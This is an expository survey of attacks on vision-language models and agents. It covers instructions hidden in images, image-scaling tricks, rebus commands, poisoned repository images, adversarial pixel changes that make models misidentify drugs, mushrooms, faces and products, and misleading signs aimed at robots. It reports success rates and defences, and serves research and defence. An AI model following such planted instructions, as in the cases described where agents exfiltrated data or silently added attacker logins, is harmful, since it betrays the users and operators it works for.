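Chen and colleagues placed each image in the user's turn of the conversation, which may have helped the attacker. An agent that fetches a file itself typically receives it as a tool result, which developers train models to trust less. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to be less effective in tool results, but they did not test this.

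### An image in a public chat channel

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices and can connect to chat services such as Discord. Chen and colleagues simulated such an agent in a public channel, where a stranger can send it a message and an image. Its system prompt told it not to follow instructions in outside content, and the software wrapped strangers' messages in further warnings. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files with a sentence permitting something it would otherwise refuse. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt at every launch, so the stranger's sentence would carry the operator's authority from the next launch. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent made the exact tool call and posted nothing else that might alert people in the channel.

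Text-only attacks, even after long refinement, never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that paired a simple text message with a refined image succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues then used one image and one message to get a real OpenClaw agent to download and run a malicious script.

GPT-5.5 did worse here than on the document questions, despite all the warnings. One likely reason is that the attacker also wrote the message, which was designed to make what followed look as if it came from the agent's owner, so there was no genuine request to compete with the attacker's instructions. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of an image and a message. GPT-5.5 would have passed a text-only test perfectly, so the result is serious for anyone who has tested an agent only with text.

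### Simple defences

Chen and colleagues applied seven defences to the images from the tool test. Two add a rule to the system prompt, and two degrade the image to try to make the added text unreadable. The other three run OCR on the page and give the model the resulting text along with the original image.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
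| Rule: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Rule: call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrink the image, then enlarge it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Complete OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

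No defence brought the rate of successful attacks near zero for all three models. Marking the complete OCR text as untrusted came closest, ahead of the more elaborate method of filtering out suspected injections. The filter may have achieved little because the model could still read the removed words in the image. Blurring helped least with Gemini 3.1 Pro, as expected, since that model also follows small or faint text. Blurring a real invoice would also make its small print harder to read.

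An operator who uses only one of these models could choose a defence that leaves an attack success rate of 5% or less: shrinking and enlarging the image for GPT-5.5, filtered OCR with a warning for Claude, or marked OCR text for Gemini. But this means choosing the best-scoring defence after seeing the results. More importantly, Chen and colleagues refined the images against undefended models and did not adapt them to any of the defences. An attacker could repeat the search with a defence in place, so each defence would probably perform worse against such an attacker than it does in the table.

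### Text that appears when software shrinks an image

Some attacks work without visible words. Many products shrink large images before the model receives them. The software calculates each pixel of the small image from a group of pixels in the large one, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who works out the formula can alter the pixels with the most weight so that words a person can't see in the large image appear in the small one. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) compares this to sampling a patterned ribbon as it moves past, where sampling too seldom produces a pattern quite unlike the real one.

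The security company Trail of Bits made this attack work on the command-line tool, web interface and programming interface for Google's Gemini, on Google's Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's agent. In the main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. The tool showed no preview. The model followed the text that had emerged and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects applications. Nobody had to approve the email because the Zapier connection's default configuration allowed every tool call automatically.

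The post gives no success rates. Resizing lets an attacker hide instructions from the reader, but the model may still follow the user's request instead. Chen and colleagues found that on the stronger models, text faint enough to escape a reader also failed to influence the model. Resizing removes that trade-off, because text the reader can't see in the original image can become clear to the model once the image is resized.

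Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, failing that, show users the image that the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original instead. A size limit also protects unattended workflows, where nobody would see a preview. A scanner that runs OCR on the original file would miss the text, as a person would, so it would need to check the resized copy. Trail of Bits considers the strongest protection to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call.

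### Commands without words

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes images that convey instructions without text. In one rebus, pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe stand for "print hello world". The model interpreted the instruction correctly and wrote the program. Other picture sequences led models to read or delete a file.

Models can follow instructions conveyed by pictures alone because training has placed pictures and words with related meanings close together in their vector space, and because developers have trained them to reason about images and solve visual puzzles. An OCR filter can't catch these instructions because the image contains no text. NVIDIA concludes that defenders should screen the model's inputs, check its planned actions, and ask for confirmation before sensitive ones.

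NVIDIA reports demonstrations but no success rates. Pictures seem a poor way to specify an exact output. A rebus can suggest deleting a file, but it would be hard to spell out an attacker's email address with one. The technique matters most when a vague command is enough, or when the attacker can supply the rest of the instruction another way.

### Images in code repositories

Coding agents routinely open images that human reviewers may skip. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an academic proof of concept that exploits this difference. The attacker proposes a change to a software project. The code looks ordinary, but the project's policy files refer to an image that contains instructions for stealing secrets. A human reviewer reads the code and skips the image, and a coding agent later follows the instructions. The reference in a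 policy file may make the image look like part of the project's rules.

In 2026, the AI security vendor DeepKeep reported a similar attack called InkJect. According to IT-Online, it affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website, using a public repository that contained a doctored image. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker, without mentioning it. DeepKeep found that tilting or distorting the text in the image stopped OCR scanners from reading it, while the models still could.

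The example is plausible because adding a login system is close to what the developer had asked for, and Cao and colleagues found that such overlap makes a model much more likely to comply. But DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem, and it reports that success rates varied between models without giving the rates. Its description of InkJect as a new class of vulnerability is hard to accept, because Cao and colleagues had already published tests of on-screen instructions in 2025.

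The software around a model can affect whether it follows a planted instruction. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes a test in which Claude Opus followed the instruction in the coding tool Antigravity, then recognised the deception and deleted its output before finishing. The same model refused in a different tool.

### What the laboratories report

Hyrax also states that no vendor publishes refusal rates for instructions embedded in images. Laboratories do publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The closest figures are for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and VentureBeat reports such figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts. In a restricted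 coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts.

If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts and practically all within 200. Fewer succeeded in practice, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others almost impossible, even with many attempts, a difference that the single-attempt average doesn't show.

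Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model's largest agent-safety gains were in this area, across coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, though a sample of that size is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. On a general prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

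Anthropic groups these results by the agent's setting, and a browser agent may receive the same words both as page text and in a screenshot, so the figures don't show how Opus 5 handles an instruction that appears only in an image. A low success rate after 15 attempts also doesn't rule out a high one after many more. On Opus 4.7, Chen and colleagues' method succeeded on 4% of pages without refinement and on 47% with up to 1,600 attempts.

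## Images altered so that the model sees something else

An attacker who can't make a model follow an instruction may still be able to make it misread an image by using an adversarial example, a picture with small alterations that mislead the model but not a person. Training the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore outsiders' instructions doesn't prevent this error, because the model is carrying out a legitimate request from its user and reporting what it perceives.

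### From ostriches to commercial classifiers

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper they presented at a conference in 2014. They took a photograph *x* that a classifier *f* labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change *r* that would produce a label *l* of their choice:

minimise |*r*| subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

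AlexNet, an influential classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals.

Whether an altered image fools a model depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. In a test on handwritten digits, deliberate alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, cut a classifier's accuracy to zero. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable to people.

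Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes to an image can fool neural networks mainly because the networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight *w*ᵢ and adding up the results. An attacker who moves every pixel value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε × Σ|*w*ᵢ|. Each change is too small to see, but a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values and the changes all raise the score, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues used this idea to generate altered images quickly and trained models on them, a defence now known as adversarial training.

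Szegedy and colleagues also noticed that some altered images misled networks other than the one they were built on, even networks trained on different data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured this transfer with 100 photographs and five large classifiers. They tested untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives the label the attacker chose. When they built untargeted images on one classifier, the others gave the right label for only 5% to 39% of them. Targeted images produced the chosen label on another classifier at most 4% of the time.

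Liu and colleagues then used four classifiers at once to build each targeted image, allowing somewhat larger changes, and tested it on the fifth. The chosen label now appeared in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which classifier they tested. They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. Of the targeted images built using several classifiers, 76% received labels irrelevant to the real content, and 18% received labels close to the chosen one.

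Their measurements also complicated the linear explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues, which linked transfer to changes that line up with a model's weights. In the larger classifiers, the direction that changed the score fastest in one model was almost perpendicular to that in another. However, the boundaries around the images that each model labelled correctly lined up, so a change that crossed the boundary on one model usually crossed it on the others.

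### A red light and the answer "go"

The same method works on a VLM, even though it writes text instead of choosing from a list of labels. NVIDIA showed this in a traffic-light demonstration with PaliGemma 2. The attacker has the model's weights and can alter the picture, but can't change the question, which asks the model whether to stop or go.

Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in this setup it writes the one with the highest logit. NVIDIA's program calculated how each pixel affected the gap between the logits for "go" and "stop", adjusted the pixels slightly to favour "go", and repeated this 20 times.

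| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the difference between their scores. At step 4, "stop" was still about 3.7 times as likely as "go", but by step 20, "go" was roughly 3,400 times as likely as "stop". Most of the shift came from a fall in the score for "stop", since the score for "go" rose by less than two points.

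NVIDIA also used the procedure to make the model answer "eject". A conventional classifier with two labels could not give that answer, and software that expects only "stop" or "go" may not handle it safely. The example illustrates the mechanism clearly, but an outside attacker usually doesn't know the exact question, let alone a commercial model's weights.

### Aiming at an encoding

Without the weights, an attacker has to rely on transfer, usually from openly available image encoders. The aim is then to make the altered image's encoding resemble that of another picture, whatever the user goes on to ask. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, use this standard objective, written here with shorter symbols:

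choose *x* to maximise Σ Sim(*f*(*x*), *f*(*t*)) over all *f* in *E*, subject to ‖*x* − *s*‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *s* is the source, the picture people are meant to see, and *t* is the target, the picture the model is meant to perceive. The altered image is *x*. *E* is the set of open encoders, *f* is any one of them, and *f*(*x*) is the vector it produces from *x*. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Σ sums the similarities across the encoders, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues attacked several classifiers together.

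The expression ‖*x* − *s*‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on that change. With ε at 8/255, no colour value can change by more than 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. The target can also be a phrase, because these encoders come with a text encoder trained to give a caption an embedding close to that of the picture it describes.

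Zhang and colleagues deliberately used techniques that researchers had known for years, to show what even an unsophisticated attacker could do.

### Honest answers about the wrong picture

The threat model has three parties. The model is a deployed VLM that receives an image and a question. The adversary controls the image and, in some cases, the question. The observer is whoever is supposed to accept the result, usually a person who sees the image beside the model's answer. In the content screening experiments, the observer instead recognises forbidden material that the model has missed. An attack succeeds only if the model's response serves the adversary's purpose and the observer sees what the adversary intended. An image covered in obvious static would fail with most observers, even if the model misread it.

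To find the limits of such attacks, Zhang and colleagues imagine an adversary who can show people one picture while the model perceives any other picture the adversary chooses. The model still answers honestly, so no picture would make a model with access to the news name a living billionaire when someone asks who died today. But the adversary could post an image of a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, altered so that the model perceives a portrait of Elon Musk, and ask who it is. The model would correctly identify the portrait as Elon Musk, and readers, who see only the headline, would think he had died.

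Zhang and colleagues call this authority laundering, because a false claim gains credibility when it comes from a model that people trust. They also use it to answer critics who have long doubted that adversarial examples matter outside the laboratory. A person can easily check a label on a photograph, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a picture is genuine usually asks because they can't tell.

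#### Historical photographs

Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to match the encoding of the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models about the authenticity of each picture, five times per picture, which gave 40 answers per model. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5%, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5% each, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. The researchers write that every model except Claude failed in most cases, but Qwen failed in slightly less than half.

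These rates may partly reflect models detecting the tampering rather than misperceiving the pictures. ChatGPT's answer about the moon landing described the image as altered or synthetic, and the researchers had indeed altered it. In a separate test, models shown an original portrait beside its altered version could identify the altered one by its visible noise. A model that detected such noise in a news photograph might call it fake without perceiving anything like "fake news". Altering the same photographs equally strongly toward a neutral target would show how much of the effect comes from noise alone.

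#### Medicines and food

Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of its packaging so that models would see it as Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, then asked six models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, said yes in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. Noise alone would not lead a model to call a dangerous drug safe, but the test used only one picture, and the attack needed four times the usual limit on pixel changes.

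They also altered a picture of a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, to match an edible oyster mushroom. When a user asked Grok to confirm a post recommending the mushrooms for soup, it did. The researchers reported their findings to xAI, Grok's developer, in February 2026 and had received no response when they published.

#### Faces

The identity test is the most systematic of the three kinds of test that concern what people believe. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures to match each of the other nine, producing 90 images. They left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which generally refuse to identify people in pictures.

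| Model | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, the same pattern that Liu and colleagues had found for classifiers. The chosen identity appeared more often when both people were the same gender. The test included only ten people, so differences in pose or photographic style could explain part of this gender effect.

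A policy of refusing to name people gives incomplete protection. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of an article about a drug arrest to match a picture of Musk. Grok and Qwen named him every time, while Claude and GPT declined to answer. When the altered screenshot instead showed an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, whose name was in the text, Claude and GPT no longer refused and named Musk in every attempt. Of the six models, only Llama identified the actor.

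Searching for the picture online may not reveal the mistake either. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump, so an agent that searches the web with the same image could find results that seem to confirm its mistake.

#### Products

In the shopping tests, all the models initially recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock over a $50 watch. After Zhang and colleagues altered the cheaper watch's picture to match a Rolex, all of them recommended the cheaper watch. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, chose a watch made of candy from a page of Amazon results because its picture had been altered to match an Apple Watch. A seller could also use this method to harm a competitor. When the picture of a real Apple Watch was altered to match a toy candy watch, most models switched to a Samsung.

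These are individual demonstrations with pictures the researchers selected by hand, so they don't show how often an arbitrary seller would succeed. Zhang and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because a real attacker could try many versions in private and post only one that works. That is reasonable if the attacker can choose among many pictures, but less convincing if they have to use a particular photograph or can't predict the question.

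### What resists the attack or exposes it

Prominent text in an image makes it harder to fool a model about what the image shows. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news screenshot, the attack failed on every model, presumably because the models could read the article. The researchers had to alter the text as well. Even then, the model read the real headline correctly when the user asked what the article said about the person. An invoice is therefore a less promising target than a product photograph, at least when the user asks about the text.

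A long answer can reveal that the model has perceived the wrong thing. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes over new ones and praised their "Air Jordan styling", although the shoes in the picture had no brand. In another test, Grok told a user that Tylenol was unsafe in pregnancy and then explained the dangers of Roaccutane. An attentive reader would notice the wrong name. When the question asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong verdict without the explanation. An agent that passes only a yes, a number or a product choice to other software also leaves out this clue.

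The changes can also be visible, especially in high-resolution pictures. In the identity test, halving the usual limit to 4/255 meant that all four models almost never gave the attacker's chosen identity, while doubling it to 16/255 raised the rate substantially. Larger changes therefore make the attack more likely to succeed but also easier to notice. An attacker may accept some visible noise if they need only a fraction of readers to believe a rumour, or if they expect no person to look at the picture.

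Newer methods achieve more with small changes. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on six commercial models at three limits on the size of the change. Its average success rate was 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. Across ten commercial models, the average at 16/255 was 77.1%. The target model described both the altered image and the attacker's chosen picture, and an attempt counted as successful if a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5.

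Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% at a high reasoning setting. The difference is small, but reasoning seems unlikely to help much when it starts from a misperceived image.

### Why perceptions transfer better than commands

These results seem to contradict the finding that altered pixels almost never force an exact tool call on a commercial model. To check whether low resolution explained the earlier failures, Chen and colleagues built one of their attacks on open VLMs that accept high-resolution images, but that attack never succeeded.

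Much of the difference comes from how exact the model's output must be. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a panda for a dog can succeed with any of the thousands of sentences that describe a dog. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 making this mistake with one altered image. A tool call has to be exact, and Chen and colleagues point out that small differences in how models split text into tokens or format a conversation can spoil it. Across the studies, success rates are highest for hiding what a picture shows, lower for substituting a chosen subject, and lowest for forcing a chosen string.

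However, image attacks can fail to transfer between models even when many different answers would count as success. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) built images that made open VLMs answer harmful requests. Across more than 40 models, the images had little or no effect on any model they weren't built on, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Transfer was strong only when the researchers attacked eight models nearly identical to the target, and even then it failed on a version that had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

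Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it acts. Two models can give the same output for every input but arrange their internal vectors differently, as if one set had been rotated. A change to the input then affects both models identically, but a change made directly to the first model's internal vectors may do almost nothing in the second, because the same direction represents something else there. If the rotation is random and the vectors have *H* dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second model is about √(2/(π*H*)) of the effect on the first, or around 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions.

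Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the natural input for a VLM's language model, while an image acts more like a direct change to the model's internal vectors. In their tests, text jailbreaks transferred between VLMs, in some cases with complete success, but image jailbreaks transferred only if the models arranged their visual vectors in similar ways.

The success of Zhang and colleagues' images is compatible with this account, although those are images too. An image is the encoder's natural input, and encoders trained on similar pictures and captions probably learn to recognize the same things in a picture. Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of an open encoder and those of a VLM they attacked represent the same pictures in similar ways. An attack on perception can rely on this similarity, but a jailbreak or a forced command must also control how the language model responds,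 which varies much more between models.

The altered pixels suggest that the attack works by adding faint traces of the target that many models recognise and people overlook. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that changes which failed to transfer to other models looked like evenly spread noise, and commercial models sometimes described the resulting images as blurry or abstract. They achieved success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 by building recognisable details of the target into parts of the picture. When Zhang and colleagues started from random pixels and optimised them toward the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette emerged, along with fragments of the words.

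Transfer rates vary, though. In Nie and colleagues' tests, Li and colleagues' method succeeded 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 77.2% for the newer method. The two papers used different test conditions, but the gap suggests that newer models resist some older attacks and that attackers have since caught up.

An attacker can make an agent issue a precise tool call by altering an image, without having to write the call. If a user asks an agent to buy the better of two watches, and an altered picture makes the worse one look like a Rolex, the agent will write a valid order for the worse watch, with the correct product number and address.

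## Signs and patches in front of a robot's camera

A model that reads invoices can, in principle, treat everything on the page as information and take instructions only from its user. A robot can't, because it has to obey some of the writing around it, such as a stop sign or a road closure notice, even when its user has told it to keep going.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the resulting problem trust boundary confusion. An agent has a typed instruction from its user and sees a conflicting one in the scene, with no reliable way to decide which to follow. They illustrate this with three signs that all tell a car to turn right. One leads traffic around a roadblock, one points to a car park, and an attacker has put up the third to send the car off a cliff. The car would go off the cliff if it obeyed every sign and hit the roadblock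 if it ignored them all. It can't tell the signs apart by their wording, which is identical, and the image doesn't show who put them up.

### Agents that read signs and ignore them

Chang and colleagues tested seven VLMs as agents that turn a picture and a typed request into a plan of tool calls. They used 250 image-editing cases and 100 household-robot cases, and added a line of plain text to each picture. Some lines were misleading, such as an order to do a different task, and others were helpful, such as a notice that the user's request was not allowed. The text counted as successful if the agent's plan ended up closer to the goal in the added text than to the user's goal, which is a looser test than requiring an exact tool call.

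Most of the models could read the added text more than 80% of the time, but they usually left it out of their plans. The table shows how often each agent followed the text in the image-editing cases, with and without the mitigation that Chang and colleagues propose.

| Model | Misleading text | Helpful text | Misleading, with mitigation | Helpful, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
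| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 resisted every attack but also ignored nearly every legitimate notice, which would be dangerous in a vehicle. A test that counts only attacks would miss this problem. GPT-5's behavior fits the earlier finding by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues that models tend to follow a typed instruction over a conflicting one in an image.

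Chang and colleagues write that most models were more susceptible to misleading text than to helpful text. In these image-editing results, six of the seven models were more susceptible to helpful text, so the claim must rest mainly on the household-robot cases. The helpful texts in the image-editing tests were also copyright notices and requests not to edit a picture, which are quite different from a stop sign.

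The wording of the text affected how often GPT-4o followed it. Plain misleading text succeeded 7.8% of the time in this part of the study. The rate rose to 28.7% when the text also told the agent to disregard its earlier instructions and claimed that its task was complete. Adding a warning raised the success rate of misleading text to 18.7% and that of helpful text from 55.9% to 65.0%, so warnings can make both real and false notices more effective. Combining every technique cut the rate for misleading text to 4.7%, perhaps because the command was harder to pick out in a long text. No wording raised the small Qwen model's rate above 6%.

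An attacker with Qwen's weights could succeed far more often by altering pixels across the whole picture, up to 94% of the time for misleading goals. The same altered pictures worked at most 14% of the time on InternVL and 1.3% on GPT-4o. An attacker on the street can't alter every pixel a robot's camera records, so this result matters more for image-editing software than for robots.

### Asking a second model to judge the sign

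The mitigation splits the agent's work into three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares that list with the user's request and a set of rules for the setting, then classifies the text as helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan, either following the text if it is helpful or with an instruction to ignore it if it is misleading.

The second call is essential. When Chang and colleagues used the first call alone, Gemini followed misleading text 36.0% of the time, up from 5.5%, and Claude did so 29.1% of the time, up from 11.5%. Presumably the words influenced the models more once they arrived as typed text. A simpler filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked all of the misleading text, but also all of the helpful text.

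With the complete mitigation, the more persuasive wordings succeeded less than 6% of the time on GPT-4o, and the agent still followed at least 80% of helpful notices. The mitigation did much worse against the white-box pixel changes, which still succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases on Qwen. JPEG compression reduced that rate to 3% to 8%. Three calls also take longer than one, which is a drawback in a moving car.

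Another weakness is that the judging model can assess only whether a sign is plausible, not who put it there. It could dismiss a billboard that tells traffic to turn, but a good copy of an official closure notice would probably fool it, as it would a human driver. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker now has to deceive two steps instead of one, but this still needs to be tested with signs written to deceive both.

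Their physical and driving cases are single demonstrations, but they show both errors clearly. A robot arm running GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and picked up the painted toy. It also refused a legitimate task because a nearby artwork had words that looked like an instruction. In edited street scenes, an unprotected agent turned because of an advertisement and drove past a road-closure sign. The mitigation corrected all four mistakes.

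### CHAI and the wording of a false sign

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) had already shown that carefully chosen signs could mislead robots much more often than Chang's plain text did. They attacked GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, both now old models, in three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide what to do at a crossing, and another drone had to find a particular police car. The attacker knew the robot's standing instructions, could test ideas on the model beforehand and could put up a sign, but could not touch the robot or see the model's weights.

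A language model proposed short phrases, and software added each one to several pictures of the scene and recorded the target model's answers. A second search then chose the phrase and colours that worked best across all the pictures. On these pictures, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 72.8% of the time for landing, 81.8% for driving and 92.0% for tracking. (The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking, but its results don't contain that figure.) New pictures are a fairer test, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see:

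| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Object tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

In the driving test, InternVL gave the wrong answer a third of the time even with no sign in view, so its result is less alarming than it first appears. GPT-4o made few mistakes without the sign, so the sign caused nearly all of its errors. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better.

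Designing a sign for one exact picture raised the landing success rate on GPT-4o to 84.4%, but the rate fell to 48.4% on new pictures. The wording mattered more than the colours. For landing, a poor phrase in good colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours 25.5%, and a good phrase in good colours 72.8%. In a flight simulator where the drone kept moving and the light changed, a sign on the hazardous roof diverted the drone in 92% of runs.

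Much of the difference from Chang's results probably comes from the user's request. Chang's agents had an explicit instruction that conflicted with the text in the picture, whereas Burbano's robots had an open question, such as which roof was safe, and the sign had an answer on it. Two of the signs also resembled data injection more than a command, because the roof sign contained a false claim and the one in the tracking test labelled a civilian car as a police vehicle.

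Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a corridor. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. They scored each model's commands on photographs from the car's camera, taken under varied lighting and with the sign and obstacle in different positions. Without a sign, GPT-4o's command was to proceed 4.3% of the time. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign to the side. The figures for InternVL, in the same order, were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. One of GPT-4o's explanations included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

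### Distance, light and viewing angle

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with fewer advantages, who doesn't know what the user has asked and can't test anything on the target system. The attacker does know the name the system's instructions use for the model, and in a small preliminary test, models were more likely to follow written commands that used that name. Ling and colleagues printed commands on everyday objects, such as a paper bag, and put them in the path of a small ground vehicle.

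The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B. In the main physical test, between 80% and 98% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. An attempt counted as a success if the attacker's target word appeared in the response, which is a lenient criterion. The next table gives the range of success rates across the six models under different conditions.

| What changed | Easiest condition | Success | Hardest condition | Success |
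|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Daytime | 61–100% | Night | 55–97% |
| Distance | 1 metre | 81–99% | 5 metres | 5–36% |
| Blur from the ground surface | Smooth floor | 67–99% | Rough grass | 25–55% |
| Viewing angle | Head-on | 67–99% | 60 degrees | 3–31% |

Darkness made little difference. Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as highly robust to viewpoint holds only up to about 45 degrees, where success was still between 53% and 82%. At 60 degrees the attack mostly failed, but volunteers gave the text a middling score for legibility, so a person walking past might still be able to read a sign that no longer affects the robot.

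The limit on distance matters more for cars than for slow indoor robots. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers the last four metres in about 0.3 seconds, so a command on a paper bag would come too late to change much. An attacker could use larger letters, but this would make the sign more obvious. A slow robot keeps taking pictures as it approaches, and the text gets larger in each one. The rates above are for separate attempts and don't show what happens over a whole journey, where one bad command might be enough to cause harm, or the system might correct the error using the next picture.

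Burbano and colleagues got GPT-4o to follow signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which an English-speaking passer-by might not understand. Ling and colleagues tested such commands more systematically and found that the success rate depends heavily on the model. Commands in Chinese, French and Spanish succeeded 87% to 88% of the time on GPT-4o but only 19% to 24% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo, even though GPT-4 Turbo followed 98% of the English commands.

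The defences in Ling's study had the same problem as Chang's filter. Hiding all text from the model worked best but also removed the signs that a navigation system needs. Hiding only suspicious keywords kept the useful signs but let more attacks through, since a harmful command can be made up of ordinary words.

### How a patch disrupts a robot without words

An attacker can interfere with a VLA model without using text. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that disturbs the model's visual vectors or its choice of movement. The method is the same as for other adversarial examples, except that the pattern has to keep working as the arm and the objects move.

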